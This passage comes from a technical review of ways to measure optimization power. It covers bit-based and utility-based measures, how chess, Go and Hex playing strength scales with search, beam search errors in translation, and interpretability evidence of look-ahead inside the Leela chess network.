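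The comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a follow-up by Yudkowsky, include an even starker case. A program has to print ten million binary digits in which every digit matches its neighbors. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Printing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but worth fewer bits, because far more strings qualify.

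Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once, but that it would be very hard for a searcher that could only submit strings and get a yes or no. In his view, difficulty should be measured by how hard it is to find a method that solves the task. Another reply, from the 2012 discussion, is that resources affect the score by affecting the result. A real machine that tries every possibility will usually run out of time before it achieves anything, so it scores nothing. On this view, the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and an algorithm has no defined optimization power on its own.

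Yudkowsky at first suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, but conceded that this was naive. In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same for both, but blind guessing, at one guess per operation, would also get about 40 bits from a trillion operations. To get 80 bits, it would need about 10²⁴ operations, some 600 billion times as many as the second mind used. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

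Subtracting the bits that blind guessing would have gained with the same effort seems a better correction than division. The earlier planner made 98,400 quick estimates and 6,561 full comparisons, or about 105,000 evaluations. Drawing that many plans at random and keeping the best would be worth 16.7 bits. If the planner finds the best plan, it gets 39.3 bits, so 22.6 come from choosing where to look. This method counts a quick estimate as the same effort as a full comparison, and it still depends on the default, but it distinguishes strength due to a search's size from strength due to a good heuristic.

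### Blindness to how much better an outcome is

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. Armstrong objected that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the existing one yet only slightly better, and that an AI which found it would be nothing to fear. A commenter replied that this is a feature of the problem, not a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, one bit is enough to find one of them, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

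That is a fair defense of the measure as a description of how hard a result was to get. But the measure doesn't show how much difference the result makes, which is what matters for questions about danger. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel therefore looked for a measure that uses utilities, which are numbers that express how good each outcome is as well as its rank.

Search power is difficult to measure from utilities because they have no natural zero or unit. As with temperature scales, either can be changed without altering what the numbers describe, which here is a set of preferences. An earlier proposal by John Wentworth converts utilities into code lengths, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed that the resulting bits are just relabeled units of utility, so expressing the same preferences in cents instead of dollars multiplies the bits by 100. They tried measuring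 each outcome relative to the worst one instead, but the score then depended on how bad the worst outcome was, even when it had no chance of happening.

### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

Three months later, in *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), they wrote down what a good measure should do. It takes a default distribution, the distribution that results from an action, and a utility function. They listed six formal requirements:

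- Small changes in any of the three change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged too.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of the two actions' scores.

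The last requirement lets the measure give a score to each outcome and then average, as Yudkowsky's does. Each requirement looks harmless, but together they leave only one kind of measure:

score = (expected utility after the action − expected utility by default) / scale

The scale is a positive number that may depend on the utilities and the default. It could be, for example, the difference in utility between two reference outcomes. If the default has a utility of 40, the action raises utility to 55, and the reference outcomes differ by 100, the score is (55 − 40)/100 = 0.15.

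The proof starts from the averaging requirement, which makes an action's score the expected value of some number attached to each outcome. The fifth requirement makes these numbers rank every gamble in the same order as utility. By a standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers can rank every gamble in the same order only if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. The attached numbers are therefore the original utilities with a new unit and a new zero, and the fourth requirement places the zero at the default.

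MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also had a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be interesting and not merely repeat expected utility. They took the result as fairly strong evidence that no measure meets all seven, but they didn't rule out that one using some subtle choice of scale might.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria. It isn't continuous, and it gives positive scores when nothing has changed, as with the 1.44 bits for a random draw. It can also rank actions in the wrong order. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 99 and 100, an action that guarantees 99 scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes scores 0.79 bits, although it is worth only 50 on average.

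Whether these are failures depends on what the measure is for. A commenter asked why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should count as less optimization than taking a menial job, just because the job pays more. The authors agreed that measuring how difficult a result is to achieve is reasonable, but suggested that people may only want to give credit for useful optimization. Difficulty and useful optimization are different quantities, and much of the trouble in this literature comes from using one number to measure both.

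### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors, suggested dropping the averaging requirement. His measure starts from the disturbance an action causes, meaning the KL divergence between the default distribution and the one the action produces. Because an agent can change a great deal to no purpose, he counts only the disturbance needed to do at least as well as the agent did. This is the smallest disturbance among all distributions with an expected utility at least as high as the one the agent achieved.

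Suppose eight equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, and an agent guarantees the one worth 6. Yudkowsky's measure gives 2 bits. The disturbance is 3 bits, since the agent has turned a one-in-eight chance into a certainty. But an agent could reach an average of 6 with a disturbance of only about 1 bit, by giving the best outcome a probability of just under a half and each lower outcome about half the probability of the one above it. Garrabrant's measure therefore gives about 1 bit.

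If the best outcome is worth 1,000 instead of 7, the default is worth about 128 on average, and guaranteeing the outcome worth 6 is a serious loss. Yudkowsky's measure still gives this guarantee 2 bits, because the order of the outcomes is the same. Garrabrant's gives it no credit. The full version, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extended to losses, gives it a negative score and meets the first five requirements. However, this version can score only distributions, not single outcomes.

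The distribution that achieves a given improvement with the smallest departure from the default multiplies each outcome's default probability by an exponential function of its utility, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Beirami and colleagues give the same formula as the solution to a problem that language model developers often try to solve, raising the average reward while paying a penalty for KL divergence. For a language model, Garrabrant's measure is therefore the smallest departure from the model's usual behavior that could produce a given improvement.

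Best-of-n moves somewhat further from the original distribution than necessary for the improvement it gives. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that it falls short of the ideal trade-off between improvement and KL divergence at small n, but comes close at around 50 candidates in one example. If quality is normally distributed, the KL divergence at 1,000 candidates is 8.5 bits, though 7.6 would be enough for the same average improvement.

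Some theoretical work uses no unit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimizing power by a number k, which is zero when the agent leaves the default distribution unchanged. As k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the states that the agent values most. The definition is general because many procedures fit it, but a k of 5 may represent different amounts of optimizing power in different procedures.

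### What a bit buys

The number of bits does not determine how much better the outcome is. That depends on how quality varies among the candidates. The most familiar case is the normal distribution, the bell curve that describes many test scores and measurements. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the best of n draws lies above the average, in standard deviations:

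(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

They report that it is accurate for n from 2 to 100 million. It gives these values:

| Candidates (n) | Bits (log₂ n) | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| 100,000,000 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

On a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the best of 1,000 people would score about 824 and the best of a million about 986. The first ten bits of selection, which pick one person from about 1,000, add 324 points to the average, and the next ten add only 162. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits, while the number of candidates doubles with each bit, so the returns to blind selection fall very quickly.

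With other distributions, the quality gained per bit is quite different. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 candidates averages 0.999, so further bits can add almost nothing. If quality has a heavy tail, so that one candidate in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 1,000, each further ten bits multiplies the level reached by 32. Some important quantities, such as the returns on inventions or the damage from disasters, are closer to the heavy-tailed case than to test scores.

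The result also depends on how one measures improvement. Beirami and colleagues proved that the winner of best-of-n beats a fresh random answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 67 percent for two candidates, 91 percent for ten and 99.9 percent for a thousand. Measured by win rate, a search has therefore made nearly all of its possible improvement after three or four bits, but measured by a heavy-tailed quantity, most of the improvement is still to come.

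No fixed number of bits could mark the start of dangerous optimization across all tasks, because the danger also depends on what is being optimized. Ten bits of optimization selects from about the top thousandth of the possibilities, and the top thousandth of email wordings differs greatly from the top thousandth of virus designs. Bits are an even less certain guide to danger when a search selects by a flawed proxy, because some of the selection then exploits the flaw.

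### Measuring AI agents by code length

Calculating bits directly requires knowing how often chance would do as well, which is seldom possible for an AI agent that uses tools over many steps. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure such systems through compression instead. If a system gives an answer a probability of p, a standard coding method can specify that answer in about −log₂ p bits to anyone who has the same system. The code gets shorter as the system can recall or work out more of the answer. The value of a component, such as a search tool, is the average number of bits it removes from the code.

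In one experiment, a small language model encoded 6,005 moves from 100 online chess games. It used 9.8 bits per move when given only the text of the games, and 6.5 when a program also listed the legal moves in each position. The list saved 3.3 bits per move, making the move actually played about ten times as likely in the model's predictions. In another experiment, the model answered questions with and without documents. Relevant documents cut the average code length for the correct answer from 24.5 bits to 6.2, while irrelevant ones saved only 3 bits and made the code longer for 24 questions out of 100.

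Measuring in bits can reveal progress that a success rate hides. A component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ contributes 90 bits, but both probabilities look like zero on a chart of success rates. Measuring in bits also shows how much additional search helps. Qin and Zhang had a system compress short stories by writing a summary from which a model could regenerate the plot, and varied how many summaries it could try. The average code was 292 bits with one attempt, 175 with eight, and 128 with 64. The first three doublings of the number of attempts shortened the code by an average of about 39 bits each, and the next three by about 16 each.

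Code length avoids some of the older objections because the default is explicitly the same system without the component, and the computing budget is part of the description. Qin and Zhang stress that the results hold only relative to the task, the budget and the standard for an acceptable answer. Their experiments were small, and some of the numbers reflect the coding scheme as much as the agent. For example, when a protein-designing system received feedback on its failed attempts, its success rate rose from 68 to 98 percent and its average code fell from 403 bits to 28. Encoding a success takes only a few bits, whereas a failure requires spelling out the whole protein, which takes more than a thousand, so nearly all of the reduction comes from having fewer failures to encode.

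The larger limitation is that code length usually measures how well a system can reproduce a given target, which need not be the best outcome or even a good one. In the chess experiment, the target was whatever moves the players made, including blunders. An engine that always found the best move would predict those games poorly and need a longer code than a weak program that made human mistakes. The legal-move list scored 3.3 bits without comparing any moves. The protein experiment comes closer to measuring search because it accepted any sequence that passed a test, but it treated all passing sequences as equally good.

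## Experiments that raise or lower search and measure the outcome

Measuring search in bits requires a default distribution, and for most systems nobody knows that distribution. When the search is a program wrapped around a neural network, researchers can measure its effect more directly by turning the search up or down, changing nothing else, and recording how much the system's performance changes. Most of these experiments use board games and report the result as an Elo rating.

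### Elo ratings

Elo ratings are numbers whose differences predict results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap | Expected share of the points | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
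| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and about 120 points doubles them.

A chess rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings in the same pool. The searchless chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 against other programs there. They suggest that people tend to resign lost games that programs play out, that the two pools may have drifted apart, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a leading list of chess engines in April 2026. The 208-point difference implies that Stockfish should score about 77 percent against Leela, but the 757-point difference between Stockfish and the searchless network's 2895 can't be interpreted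 this way because the ratings come from different pools.

Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where this fails and the ratings carry no information.

### One network with five amounts of search

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. He then tested it with no search and with four amounts of search against Stockfish 13, which he limited to a fixed number of positions per move.

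The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, as do Leela and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The network supplies two heuristics. Its policy gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and its value estimates how the game will end. Each round of search starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every step on the way, it takes the move with the highest total of

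Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found behind that move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of visits to the move. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, for a total of 0.19. Move B has a probability of only 0.05 and a lower average value of 0.05, but just 4 visits, so its total is 0.20 and the next round explores B. The network then evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages along the path. Extra rounds therefore make the tree both deeper and broader, in proportions that depend on the heuristics.

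| Rounds of search per move | Rating | Gain | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 | 69% |

Search added almost 1,600 points to the same network, but the gain per doubling shrank from about 141 points between 100 and 1,000 rounds to about 41 between 10,000 and 100,000. Some of this decline may come from following several lines at once. To save time, the program followed 4 at 10,000 rounds and 16 at 100,000, so it chose some lines before it had the results of others.

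The table shows no special jump when search begins. If playing without search counts as one round, going to 100 rounds takes 6.6 doublings. These added an average of about 120 points each, no more than each of the next few doublings did. The comparison is rough because Braun took no measurements between 0 and 100 rounds, and the ratings depend somewhat on the opponent. With 100 rounds, the network rated 2456 against one version of Stockfish and 2328 against a weaker one.

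### Rating points per ply

Chess programmers have run experiments like this for more than forty years, at first by varying only search depth, measured in plies (one ply is a move by one player). When Ken Thompson had his program Belle play itself in the early 1980s, each extra ply between 3 and 9 added roughly 200 rating points, with little sign of the diminishing returns that most programmers had expected. Other programmers got similar results with their own programs.

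The decline showed up in longer experiments at greater depths. Around 2000, the commercial program Fritz 6 played seven matches of 3,000 games each against a copy of itself that searched one ply less. The sixth ply was worth 169 rating points and the twelfth only 84, so the deeper program's expected score fell from 73 percent to 62 percent. As depth increased, it won fewer games and drew more, but its share of losses hardly changed. This suggests that the shallower program had become good enough to hold more draws, so some of the decline reflects how chess works rather than a weakness in deep search. Each extra ply brought a smaller gain but did not require less computation, because every ply multiplies the number of positions.

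Deeper search still helped on average at every depth in these matches. Game-tree pathology, in which looking further ahead makes play worse, may have affected individual positions, but it was too rare to reverse the overall result.

How a program distributes its search can matter as much as how much it searches. Ruoss and colleagues entered Stockfish 16 in their tournament twice, with about the same total thinking time. One version spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and was rated 2711. The other had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, so it could drop bad moves early and concentrate on promising ones, and it was rated 2935. The 224-point difference gives the second version an expected score of 78 percent against the first, and it is larger than the gain Braun's network got from its last tenfold increase in search.

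### Replacing search with a better heuristic

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, shows how much search can add even to a very good heuristic. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports a tournament in which the program had an Elo rating of 5185 when it could search for five seconds per move. Its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would score about one point in 211,000 games against the full program. No tournament could measure that directly, so the gap has to be inferred from results against players of intermediate strength.

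The network alone, with no lookahead, was still strong. It rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using a tree search on 176 graphics processors. With that gap, AlphaGo Fan would be expected to score 63 percent against the network.

Much of that network's skill came from earlier searches. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself with tree search, which usually found better moves than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network's probabilities to match the search results and its values to match the winners of the games. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeated over 29 million games. In Braun's smaller project, training took an estimated 100 billion rounds of search.

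The searchless chess network was also trained on the results of search. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish evaluations that would have taken a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days, or 24 years, to compute. Training compressed those results into a heuristic that takes one step to apply. The heuristic works well, but it gives nearly the same score to a forced win in three moves and one in five. Because the network also has no memory of its previous moves, it can switch between winning plans and let the opponent escape. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish's search choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated all five above 99 percent.

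Their tournament also lets us compare two networks at three levels of search. The policy alone plays its most probable move, the value network looks one move ahead and picks the position it rates highest, and the full program runs 400 rounds of tree search.

| Network | Policy alone | One step with the value network | 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
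| Leela's lead | 515 | 426 | 388 |

The 400 rounds added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's, so the same search helped the stronger heuristic less. Leela's lead also shrank as search increased, because search corrects some of a weaker heuristic's mistakes. But the lead did not disappear, and improving the network still strengthens engines that already search a great deal. AlphaGo Zero's developers gained more than 600 points by changing the type of network and about 600 more by combining its policy and value networks into one, though faster evaluation accounts for part of the second gain. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, added over 100 points to Leela with a network better suited to the geometry of the board. New versions of major engines rarely gain more than 50 points, and the improved Leela later beat Stockfish in major tournaments.

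### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones measured the trade-off between heuristic quality and search more systematically, in the board game Hex. Players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex suits the experiment because changing the size of the board changes the game's difficulty. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had the versions for each board size play one another.

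After an initial stretch with no improvement, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points, until play was perfect. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones compares this with a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time, because it holds two thirds of the numbers. This game is best-of-n search with chance in place of quality of play, and it would add 120 points per doubling, or 400 per tenfold increase. Hex players did slightly better than that. Jones calls the resemblance suggestive but says it could be a coincidence.

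Jones then took networks for the 9×9 board, all trained with searches of 64 positions, and varied how many positions they searched per move during play, from 1 to 512. Each network's rating rose along an S-shaped curve as search increased. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play. For example, a player that needed to search 450 positions per move would need only 30 after ten times as much training, and 2 after a hundred times as much. The trade stops at one position, the smallest possible search.

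This ratio surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to take much less compute than training. He expected this because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. In their model, Hubinger and colleagues divide training by the number of situations for the same reason.

Jones had wondered whether performance in Hex would jump at some level of computation, which might indicate that a network had acquired a key insight, but the curves were smooth. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a smoothly bending curve to data from one of his networks and accurately predicted its performance with more search than the data covered. Jones did find a threshold for useful training, though not for search. Players trained below a minimum amount did no better than chance, and that minimum grew fourfold with each increase in board size.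 He cautions that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

### How much planning a learner needs

MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns a model of how its actions affect the world and runs Monte Carlo tree search inside that model. It can use the search to work out what its network should learn, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions when it is tested. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed these uses separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, Go on a 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. In the scores below, 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full program.

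| Where MuZero used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one step of planning for learning | 46.7 |
| Only to work out what to learn | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions in training | 66.7 |
| Both uses in training, none in the test | 90.3 |
| Everywhere | 100 |

About four fifths of the benefit of full search came during training, and most of it remained after search was removed. The exceptions were 9×9 Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum), which both benefited strongly from search during the test.

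Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the search that trained the network to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of rounds the same. The limit made little difference on most tasks, and two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Go and Sokoban. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, deep search trees made the results worse.

More search during the test helped little and sometimes hurt performance. When trained programs ran 625 rounds of search per action instead of their usual 10 to 50, the median score fell by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator removed that source of error, but extra search still added only about 2 points at the median. Scores in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled with the simulator, although the simulator also revealed information the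 player could not normally see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. In unfamiliar mazes, performance began to fall after 125 rounds with the learned model and at 3,125 with the simulator. The better model delayed the decline but did not prevent it, because the network's policy and value still contained errors.

Search during training also uses computation that could go towards learning. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave AlphaZero a fixed training budget in 9×9 Go and varied the number of rounds of search per move from 2 to 64. AlphaZero learned most efficiently with about 8 rounds. Longer searches gave the network better examples but left less of the budget for updating it. Braun's chess program used 300 to 800 rounds per move in training, so the best amount evidently depends on the game and the budget.

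### When a broader search finds worse answers

MuZero's policy saves time during search and also improves the choice of action. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and examines every action at one step before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five rounds are enough to try each one and pick the action that leads to the highest estimated value. That did far worse than following the policy without search, even when an exact simulator supplied the consequences. The value estimates were probably least accurate for actions that the policy rarely took, since training had seldom tested them. A search that compares every action and picks the highest estimate will often choose one of these actions because its value is overestimated.

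Machine translation is an extreme example. A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible sentence in the target language, and a search program looks for the most probable one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are more possible translations of up to 20 pieces than atoms in the observable universe, so translation programs normally use beam search. Researchers could not tell how often beam search missed the most probable translation until Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so once the program has a complete translation with a probability of, say, one in a million, it can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable.

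They used the same network with three searches to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German. BLEU is a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human translation, and higher is better.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next word only | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

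For more than half the sentences, the network rated an empty translation most probable. This happens because probabilities multiply. If a good translation has 20 words and each has a probability of 0.7 given those before it, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. If the network also gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more probable. Stopping is almost never the most probable first step, so a narrow search rarely considers it. The problem was most common in long sentences, and for nearly all those above 40 word pieces the most probable translation was empty.

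Quality begins to fall well before search becomes exact. In a similar experiment in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 10 and then declined as translations became too short. A larger network produced a smaller share of empty translations, but 25.8 percent were still empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations less than a quarter as long as the original, many were only slightly longer than that minimum.

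The harm came from the evaluation favoring translations that were too short, rather than from thorough search itself. On a subset of sentences, exact search scored 37.0, the same as beam search, when its translations had to be as long as beam search's. It scored 37.9 when they had to match the length of the human translations. Dividing the model's score for each translation by its length also prevented the collapse, but exact search then reached only 36.4. Once the length error was controlled, more thorough search no longer did harm, but it improved the translations little.

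### More thinking time for people

Experimenters can't directly set how deeply a person searches, but they can change how long the person has to think. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated how deeply people planned in four-in-a-row by fitting a program to their moves. Collins and colleagues later used a similar program and report that its searches averaged 636 expansions of the tree.

In one of the original experiments, 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned more deeply when they had more time, as the fitted program was supposed to show, but they did not play better. This is probably because they also overlooked more features of the board, which canceled the benefit of deeper planning.

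The earlier finding that deeper planning accounted for part of what players gained from practice is weaker evidence about the effect of depth than matches between two copies of a chess engine whose search depths differ by exactly one ply. The players moved faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time does not explain their deeper plans. But practice also reduced their oversights, and the split of the gain between deeper planning and fewer oversights depends on the fitted program. The program's three measures (planning depth, oversights and heuristic quality) explain only 57 percent of the variation in playing strength.

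### Equal ratings from different searches

A rating measures the combined effect of search and heuristic, and very different combinations can produce almost the same rating. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero with 400 rounds of tree search rated 2470, while Leela's value network, looking one step ahead, rated 2418. The 52-point gap gives AlphaZero an expected score of 57 percent. Someone who saw only the results could not tell which player had searched a tree of hundreds of positions.

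Players that score about the same on one measure can also differ on another. The searchless network solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles and AlphaZero with tree search solved 95.6 percent, but the searchless network rated 171 points lower in the tournament. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a study of searchless chess networks, found that most methods of additional training improved puzzle accuracy but varied widely in their effect on playing strength. A network tuned on puzzles became much weaker at whole games. Search that adds hundreds of rating points can also barely help when the goal changes. In a comparison by Monroe and colleagues, adding search to a program that predicts people's chess moves raised its accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, while a newer network reached 57.1 percent without search.

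The gain from increasing search is more informative than a single rating because it separates the contribution of search from that of the starting heuristic. But it applies only to that heuristic, task and range of search. The same 400 rounds improved AlphaZero's policy by over 100 points more than Leela's, and beam search improved translations at a width of 10 but made them worse when the beam was wider. Researchers can't measure this gain for internal search, because a trained network has no setting that controls how much it searches within a forward pass. AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3055 without tree search, which could reflect excellent pattern recognition, some search inside the network, or both.

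## How much search has been found inside game-playing networks

To find out whether a network searches within its own computation, researchers examine its activations, which are the numbers that each part of the network computes and passes on to later parts. They use three main methods. In probing, they train a simple program called a probe to predict something from the activations, such as a later move in the game. In activation patching, they run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a slightly different input, and see how much the output changes. In ablation, they switch off part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero, and see how the output changes.

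A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Patching and ablation test whether the network uses it, although they can miss information that the network stores in several places. If the network clearly uses information about a future move, that is evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

### Leela's next-but-one move

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares of the chessboard, so researchers can look for traces of a future move on the square where the piece would land. Jenner and colleagues did this in puzzles with one winning line. In one example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. Black has to take it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. The knight move wins because of this rook move, which is the third move counting both sides.

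Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the full Leela network could solve but a smaller, weaker version could not. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing the activations on one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position.

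Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. About two thirds of the way through the network, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size would take a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 percent down to 37 percent.

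They also examined Leela's 360 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between squares. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, where it is used to select the first move. This connection is one of about 1.5 million in the network, but setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had much less effect.

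Other heads follow how a particular type of piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed, which should hide what it could do from there. This kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested, all of which had lines longer than three moves. The network therefore seems to represent the third move and also work out some of its consequences, which is a limited form of evaluation.

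A probe given the first move identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

These experiments establish a search depth of three moves, but only in positions chosen to need it. The selection kept one puzzle in forty and favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece there, in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. The patching results also showed no comparable effect specific to the opponent's reply, although a search in a two-player game has to take replies into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles.

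### Seven moves and a second line

Cruz extended the tests to longer puzzles, including 2,200 with seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. Probes could still identify the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves, but accuracy fell with distance. Accuracy at the seventh move was low, though better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square also affected the choice of first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes found information about the opponent's moves too, even where patching did not show that the network used it directly.

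How far Leela looks ahead depends on the type of position. The attention head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. It seems to respond to this pattern both at the start of a line and two or four moves into it. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, a head in the same layer, matters more in those that don't. Leela appears to use several specialized mechanisms, each covering certain patterns of moves, whereas a standard tree search applies one procedure to every position.

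To test for breadth, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each line's first move a probability of around one half. Patching the activations on the landing square of one line's first move made the other line's first move more likely. Patching those on the landing square of a line's third move often had the same effect, so later moves in both lines influence the decision. The attention head L12H12 carried information back along each line separately.

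This is the best evidence that Leela's network searches rather than just following one line, but the result could occur without a mechanism that compares the two lines directly. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one move makes the others more likely. The network could assess each line separately, and the choice between them could be made only when the output converts those assessments into probabilities. That would still be search by the definition used here, with at least two candidates.

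Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. Patterns learned from ordinary chess should be less useful there than a general procedure for following moves.

### Correct answers that the output rejects

Leela sometimes looks ahead correctly but still chooses the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read the network's move preferences after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

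Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent after the earlier moves had been made, so the network could finish the winning line once someone else had started it.

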